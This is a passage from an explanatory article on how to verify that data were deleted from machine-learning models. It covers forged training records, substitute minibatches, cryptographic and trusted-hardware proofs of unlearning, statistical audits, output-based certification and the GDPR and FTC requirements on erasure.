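| Auto-tuning off, minibatches of 100 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Turning auto-tuning off makes the zero-error standard workable on one card, but in these measurements it gave the largest error between cards.

Suppose a verifier has only an RTX 4090, measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on it and sets the tolerance to that value. An honest owner who trained on a V100 would fail the check, because the error between the two cards is 10 to 100 times larger. If the verifier raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ to accept that owner's record, a dishonest owner's forged record can also contain errors that large. With minibatches of 100, the slopes of the deleted example and its substitute could then differ by 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

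Thudi and colleagues reported a forging error of about 10⁻⁶ for LeNet-5 with minibatches of 1,000. That is 100 times the error from an honest rerun on the same card at this minibatch size, and ten times the error between cards. A verifier who had measured either error would reject the record, but one who allowed 10⁻⁶ for unfamiliar hardware might accept it. Baluta's experiments did not get as close. Their best substitute still left at least one weight off by 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, though with smaller minibatches of 64.

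The verifier sets the tolerance, but the owner chooses the hardware, the minibatch size and the number format. For LeNet with minibatches of 100, training in bfloat16 can raise the error in an honest record from about 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁵. A verifier who allows for this must accept substitute minibatches whose gradients differ from the original's by up to 0.1. Shorter formats speed up training on modern cards, so choosing one is not evidence of bad faith.

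*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explores whether the owner can supply extra information that removes the effect of different hardware. If that works, the verifier could set a strict tolerance without penalising honest owners for using another card. Otherwise, the verifier needs access to the original machine to require zero error, and needs to know which machine it was to use a measured tolerance.

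### Whether exact substitutes exist

An owner with an exact substitute would pass verification at any tolerance loose enough for honest records to pass. Baluta and colleagues ruled out exact substitutes only within a given dataset, so Suliman and colleagues asked whether an owner could construct one from scratch.

For minibatches of one, they prove that the owner cannot get exactly the same update from a different example if the network is fully connected, meaning each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Each first-layer unit has a bias as well as weights on the input features. The gradient for the bias equals the error signal at that unit, and the gradients for the weights equal that signal multiplied by the features. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient therefore recovers the example, provided the signal is nonzero for at least one unit.

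The ambiguity in the earlier one-weight example arose partly because the model was so simple. If it had included a constant term, predicting wx + c with c also starting at zero, the six possible pairs would have led to six different combinations of w and c. A verifier who knew the four examples could then have told which pair the owner used.

With larger minibatches, a different minibatch can produce exactly the same update. Suppose the owner keeps the labels of b examples but changes their feature values, which gives db numbers to adjust if each example has d features. If the first layer has h units, keeping their inputs unchanged imposes hb equations, and keeping the gradients of their weights unchanged imposes another hd. Whenever db is greater than h(b + d), there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many altered minibatches give the same update. For MNIST images, which have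 784 pixels, and a first layer of 100 units, this happens with minibatches of 115 or more examples.

Suliman and colleagues constructed such a minibatch from 32 MNIST images for a network with eight hidden units, with an error of about 10⁻⁷. However, the solutions are arbitrary real numbers, and a verifier can reject any image whose pixel values are not whole numbers from 0 to 255. The researchers know of no efficient way to find a solution with valid pixel values and conjecture that the search is computationally infeasible. They have not proved this, and a verifier has less protection with data such as continuous sensor readings, which have no comparable set of permitted values.

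Dixit and colleagues let the owner choose approximate substitutes from all possible examples. Their bound on the volume of suitable examples shrinks like ε^((d−k)/2), where ε is the error allowed in the gradients, d is the number of features in an example, and k is the number of directions in which changing the example barely affects its gradient. They conclude that a forger would need highly unusual data, which statistical tests on the minibatches could detect.

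That conclusion is less reassuring for a single swap in a large minibatch. Averaging over b examples divides the change in slope by b, so the substitute has to match the deleted example only to within bε. With ten features, k = 2 and a minibatch of 1,000, replacing ε with bε makes the bound 10¹² times larger. The bound still shrinks at the same rate as ε falls, but at a realistic tolerance it may be too large to exclude anything. For linear regression, the sharper version of the bound also requires the tolerance to be smaller than the deleted example's slope. Examples that the model already fits well, which Suliman and colleagues found easiest to replace, may not meet that condition.

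An owner forging a training record can search thousands of genuine examples for the substitutes that match best, and the data will look normal. Kong and colleagues compared how often each example appeared in their forged minibatches with a uniform distribution. The forged records deviated from uniform by less than the largest deviation they report for ordinary training. But if the owner claims to have used every example exactly once per epoch, a count would expose a substitute that appears twice in one epoch.

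### When the owner can choose the record

All of these defences assume that the verifier has the weights saved during the actual run, so the owner can change only the minibatches. Baluta contrasts this with an owner who released only the final model and has to produce a record later. That owner can also invent the intermediate weights, the dataset and the training settings. Baluta acknowledges that proving a step in one record is unforgeable does not rule out a different record that ends at the same final weights.

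Jia, Thudi and Papernot, three of the four researchers behind the unlearning paper, studied this weakness with Fang and others in *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* (2023). As Suliman and colleagues describe it, the owner invents a series of intermediate weights and claims a step size so small that training on any data would stay within the tolerance. The owner must know the tolerance in advance, and a verifier may find the tiny step size suspicious. Fang and colleagues also tried to reach chosen final weights from a random start by reordering genuine minibatches, but found this unlikely to work.

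Later work on evading verification changed how the owner picks substitutes, but Suliman and colleagues found that the resulting errors were similar. Forging remains a concern when researchers replace the record with a cryptographic proof, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) includes it among the attacks that such a proof must resist.

A verifier who has only the final weights cannot use any of these methods. Measuring a reproduction error requires the weights before and after a step, and the last-digit check requires the slopes at the weights where the step began.

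## What evidence could support a claim that data were deleted

Thudi and colleagues argue that a claim of unlearning is credible only if the procedure is guaranteed to remove the effect of the data and the owner provides auditable evidence of having carried it out correctly. Both are necessary because an owner could correctly run a procedure that doesn't work, or claim to have run an effective one without doing so.

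To meet the second requirement, Thudi and colleagues propose verifiable computation, in which the owner proves that a given program turned given inputs into a given output. They warn that this alone does not prevent forging. An owner can forge substitute minibatches from the old training record and then compute honestly on them. The proof would be valid, yet the deleted example would still have shaped the model by determining which substitutes the owner picked. Forbidding changes to the record would not help, because the owner could create a new one. They therefore suggest also restricting where the training data may come from, and leave the details to later work.

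### Proving that the owner ran the procedure

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, took up the proposal using cryptographic proofs. Their protocol relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Finding a second dataset with the same hash is practically impossible, so publishing a hash commits the owner to one dataset.

1. The owner attaches an identifier to each example and publishes hashes of the model, the training list and a list of deleted examples, which starts empty.
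2. After training, the owner publishes new hashes and proves that the agreed program produced the new model, and that no deleted example was among those added.
3. When someone asks for a deletion, the owner moves the example to the deleted list, runs the agreed unlearning program and proves both steps.
4. The person receives a short proof that the example is on the deleted list. Every later update must come with a proof that no example is on both lists, so the owner cannot quietly put it back.

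These proofs avoid the dispute over tolerance because the program runs in fixed-precision arithmetic, so its result either matches the committed model or does not. To keep exactly the old weights, an owner would need substitute data that produce exactly the same update at every step. Otherwise the owner can only steer a real training run towards a similar model.

Proofs of training are slow to compute even for tiny models. Eisenhofer and colleagues trained a linear regression on 100 examples with ten features each, then deleted ten examples. Proving that they had retrained the model took 4 minutes 58 seconds, and checking the proof took 1 minute 48 seconds. For a neural network with four hidden units, the proof of the initial training alone took over 24 minutes.

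Approximate methods took less time to prove. The proof took 2 minutes 18 seconds for amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the recorded updates, and 53 seconds for a method that raises the model's loss on the deleted examples. But amnesiac unlearning leaves indirect effects behind, and proving that the owner ran it does not remove them. An owner who chooses a procedure because it is quick to prove may satisfy Thudi and colleagues' second requirement but not the first.

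Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, instead used a trusted hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs a program the machine's owner cannot alter and signs a statement of what it ran. Their enclave retrains only the affected part of a model, using the sharding method of Bourtoule and colleagues. It also signs the model's later predictions, because an owner could otherwise show the verifier a properly unlearned model while still serving customers with the old one. Eisenhofer and colleagues left that problem to separate work on proving predictions.

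Weng and colleagues trained a small network on one shard of 56,073 shopping records, over 500 times as many examples as in the regression test. The scheme needed about 3 megabytes of extra storage, and accuracy stayed at about 95% after one deletion. The verifier must trust the chip maker and the programs in the enclave. Weng and colleagues assume those programs have no bugs, and they do not defend against attacks that steal the enclave's secret keys by observing its behaviour from outside. Their enclave ran on an ordinary processor with about 94 megabytes of protected memory, and they leave open how to extend the scheme to the graphics cards that train large networks.

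### Taking the choice of minibatches away from the owner

*zkUnlearner* overstates the problem when it says that neither scheme prevents forging, because Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol can fix the training program and its random seed in advance. An owner bound by those choices cannot pick minibatches freely. But an owner who chooses the seed could try many seeds and keep the most convenient one.

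*zkUnlearner* keeps the committed dataset unchanged and gives each example a hidden bit, 1 for use and 0 for deletion. The training program multiplies the example's contribution by this bit, so a deleted example contributes nothing. At each round, the program combines the old and new bits so that a 0 can never become a 1 again. Because the dataset stays fixed, the owner also cannot add new examples as substitutes.

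The owner must choose the minibatches using a verifiable random function, which produces random-looking numbers and a proof that the owner computed them correctly. With 1,024 examples and minibatches of ten, an owner who could choose freely would have about 3 × 10²³ possible minibatches to search. With the random function, the owner gets about 103 per epoch and has to use them. This makes a close match much less likely, though *zkUnlearner* does not calculate how likely it remains. The defence works only if the owner cannot change the function's key or input, because changing either would let the owner keep redrawing the minibatches.

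Random selection does not help if the dataset contains another example with almost the same gradient as the deleted one. For this case, *zkUnlearner* adds a proof that compares the gradient of every example in the minibatch with the deleted example's and flags any that are too close. It leaves open what to do with the flagged examples. Removing them could infringe the rights of the people who supplied them, and a malicious contributor could use deletion requests to remove useful data from the model.

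A flag is also weak evidence of cheating. Late in training, when many gradients are close to zero, the test could flag much of the dataset. And if two people supplied similar photographs, a model honestly retrained without the first person's photographs would still learn from the second person's.

In the *zkUnlearner* experiments, proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. Checking the proof took 0.2 seconds, and the gradient comparison, measured on a linear regression, took another 0.62 seconds. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so at this rate the 12,000-step MNIST run of Kong and colleagues would take about three hours to prove. But their network would be far larger than this one, which has only a few dozen weights. Thudi and colleagues expected verification to require too much computation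 for ordinary users and suggested that a trusted regulator could do it instead.

### Copies outside the proof

A published hash ties a proof to one dataset and one model, but the owner may have others. Before publishing the hash, the owner could copy the person's file to another server or save the old model under another name. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only the hashed files.

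All three papers state some version of this limit. Weng and colleagues exclude copied data and models from their guarantee. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not cover the case where an owner puts deleted data back under the name of a fake user, who would be hard to distinguish from an honest user who happens to have the same data. *zkUnlearner* states that nothing in its setting can stop the owner from secretly passing data to someone else.

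The old model can also influence the new one without the deleted data appearing anywhere. An owner might start retraining from weights already trained on that data, or use training examples that the old model generated or labelled. A verifier can prevent the first by requiring proof of fresh starting weights, as Eisenhofer and colleagues do. The second is harder to catch because the verifier has to know where each committed example came from. Thudi and colleagues asked for this kind of restriction on data sources, which a proof about the computation cannot provide.

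### Testing whether the procedure removes influence

Statistical audits address the first requirement, that the procedure works. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) designed one in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. The auditor sets aside some groups of examples and randomly selects half of the groups. The owner's program trains a model on the selected groups and the rest of the data, then unlearns the selected groups. The auditor sees only the resulting model and has to guess which groups were used in training. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor would do no better than chance.

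To make good guesses, the auditor first runs training and unlearning many times and records the model's confidence on each example, both when the example was unlearned and when it was never used in training. The auditor then uses a statistical theorem to convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the privacy parameter of certified unlearning. A privacy parameter of p allows the probability of any outcome after unlearning to differ from its probability after retraining by a factor of up to eᵖ, which is about 2.7 at p = 1 and about 22,000 at p = 10.

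Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and a text model on Shakespeare's plays. The task was to unlearn about a tenth of the training data. In the results below, the CIFAR-100 examples to be deleted were chosen at random.

| Procedure | Lower bound, CIFAR-100 | Lower bound, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
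| Raise the loss on the deleted data, then keep training on the rest | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Correct the weights using the curvature of the loss, then add noise | 142.5 | 4.18 |

The CIFAR-100 results are strong evidence against all three procedures. The curvature method's mathematical guarantee holds only for convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Neural network losses aren't convex, and the audit showed that the method failed on them. The second procedure did badly on photographs but passed almost perfectly on Shakespeare, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

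Procedures with guarantees that cover neural networks did much better. For the method from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, the lower bound was about zero even when the researchers set the claimed privacy parameter to 100,000. A guarantee that loose is practically meaningless, and passing the audit cannot have confirmed it. The claim could not have failed, because the auditor used only six groups and 100 runs for this method, and by the theorem even perfect guessing would have given a bound of about 3.2.

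An audit can therefore refute a claim but not establish it. A high bound means someone found a way to detect the deleted data, but a low bound may mean that the data left no trace, that the auditor guessed badly, or that the test was too small. Many certificates also allow a small extra difference, δ. The theorem assumes that δ is zero, so a bound above the claimed parameter would not strictly disprove a certificate that allows some δ.

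The audit also tests a procedure on data that the auditor chooses, so it does not show that the owner ran the procedure when a particular person asked. The verifier would also need a proof of execution to show that, and the audit and proof together would cover both of Thudi and colleagues' requirements. The audit requires 50 training runs for calibration and at least ten more for the guesses, which would be impractical for a large language model.

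### Judging the model by its outputs

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay propose certifying a model's outputs instead of comparing the model with a retrained one, partly because training records can be forged. They treat the forged and original training paths as identical, but Thudi and colleagues prove only that the two match within a tolerance. A forged record also doesn't invalidate a proof that the owner ran an agreed program on agreed minibatches.

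Their evidence about behaviour is more persuasive. Flipping the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers moved the models' weights by at most 2% but reduced accuracy by between 12% and 82%. Closeness to a retrained model's weights is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave. Retraining itself can also leave the unwanted behaviour in place. When they asked an image generator trained on openly licensed pictures for SpongeBob SquarePants, it drew him, although they report that its training data contained no images of him. They also cite work on a language model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could still infer much about the stories from other sources, such as Wikipedia.

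Their definition starts with a score for each output and a threshold that makes the output "admissible". An unlearned model must satisfy two conditions:

- on data like the retained data, its output is admissible with probability at least 1 − α;
- on data like the deleted data, its output is inadmissible with probability at least β.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, for example, a classifier scored on accuracy would have to classify at least 95% of retained data correctly and at least 90% of deleted data incorrectly. An outsider can estimate both rates from a sample, without a retrained model or a training record.

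The definition suits scores that measure agreement with a true answer, but it works badly for some of the harms that Alkhatib and colleagues want to control. If "admissible" means "reveals nothing private", the second condition would require the model to reveal private information when asked about the deleted data. The owner would need a different condition in these cases, such as a low disclosure rate on all inputs.

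Testing outputs raises two further problems. The tester needs examples like the deleted ones, so someone may have to keep the data, or something close to it, to check that the model has unlearned it. The guarantee also describes an average over a population of inputs, but an attacker can search for the rare inputs that produce a leak. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that such probing can break the statistical assumptions.

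They also answer a legal objection. Data-protection law mainly regulates the processing of personal data, so a company that controls its model's outputs may still be using data it has no right to use. They accept this but reply that unlearning has purposes beyond GDPR compliance and that separate work should address what remains in the weights.

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. They argue that neither reliably achieves the other. After a deletion request, for example, an output filter can hide a person's address without changing the model's weights. Papernot and Shumailov, who helped develop the forging argument, also co-wrote this paper.

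### What the law asks a company to show

Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, does not mention models or prescribe a method of erasure. Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles. Article 12 also requires the company to tell the person who requested erasure what it has done, normally within a month. The duty to erase applies to a model only if the model itself contains personal data.

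Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects documentation, including tests against known attacks such as membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. Evidence about leakage is therefore legally relevant, but testing ordinary outputs is not enough if someone could extract the data from the weights. The Board also says that regulators may order a company to erase an unlawfully used dataset or, where proportionate, the model itself.

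Weng and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office for the view that honouring a deletion request requires retraining the model or deleting it. The Commission required model deletion in its 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. It alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos or videos, and confirm the deletion in writing. The order addressed one company's alleged deception and did not set a general rule for individual deletion requests.

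Deleting a whole model avoids the question of whether an unlearning method works, but hidden copies could still exist. The order addressed this risk by making the company answerable for its written statement. A cryptographic proof can't rule out a copy on another server, but an investigator with legal powers may find one, or an employee may report it.

### Four claims that need different evidence

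None of these legal texts ranks technical evidence that data were deleted. The comparison below is based on the studies and texts above and is not a legal test.

| Company's claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We deleted the stored data" | Deletion logs, an inspection of storage and backups, a signed statement | The model may be unchanged |
| "We retrained without it" | A committed dataset of known origin, proof of the whole run from fresh weights, minibatches the company could not choose | The company may still have, or use, the old model |
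| "We edited the model" | Proof that the company ran the edit, and a guarantee whose conditions hold for this model | A loose guarantee may allow much of the data's influence to remain |
| "The model no longer reveals it" | Tests of the deployed system by someone trying to extract the data, including from the weights if outsiders can obtain them | The data may still influence the model, and a new attack may succeed |

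Suppose a user asks a photo company to delete their photos. If the company erases the files and adds a filter that blocks the user's face, it may be true that the files are gone and that the system no longer recognises the user, but the company has neither retrained nor edited the model. If it retrains the model without the files, it may be true that they no longer influence the model, but the model can still recognise the user from photos that a friend uploaded.

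For a large model, the company can usually offer good evidence for the first claim and test results for the last. Published proofs of retraining cover models far smaller than those in commercial use, so a regulator checking the second claim would have to inspect the company's systems and records and partly trust what the company says. The third claim is the easiest to make without support. A company that makes it should at least name the method, state the guarantee and its conditions, and say who checked that the method was run.
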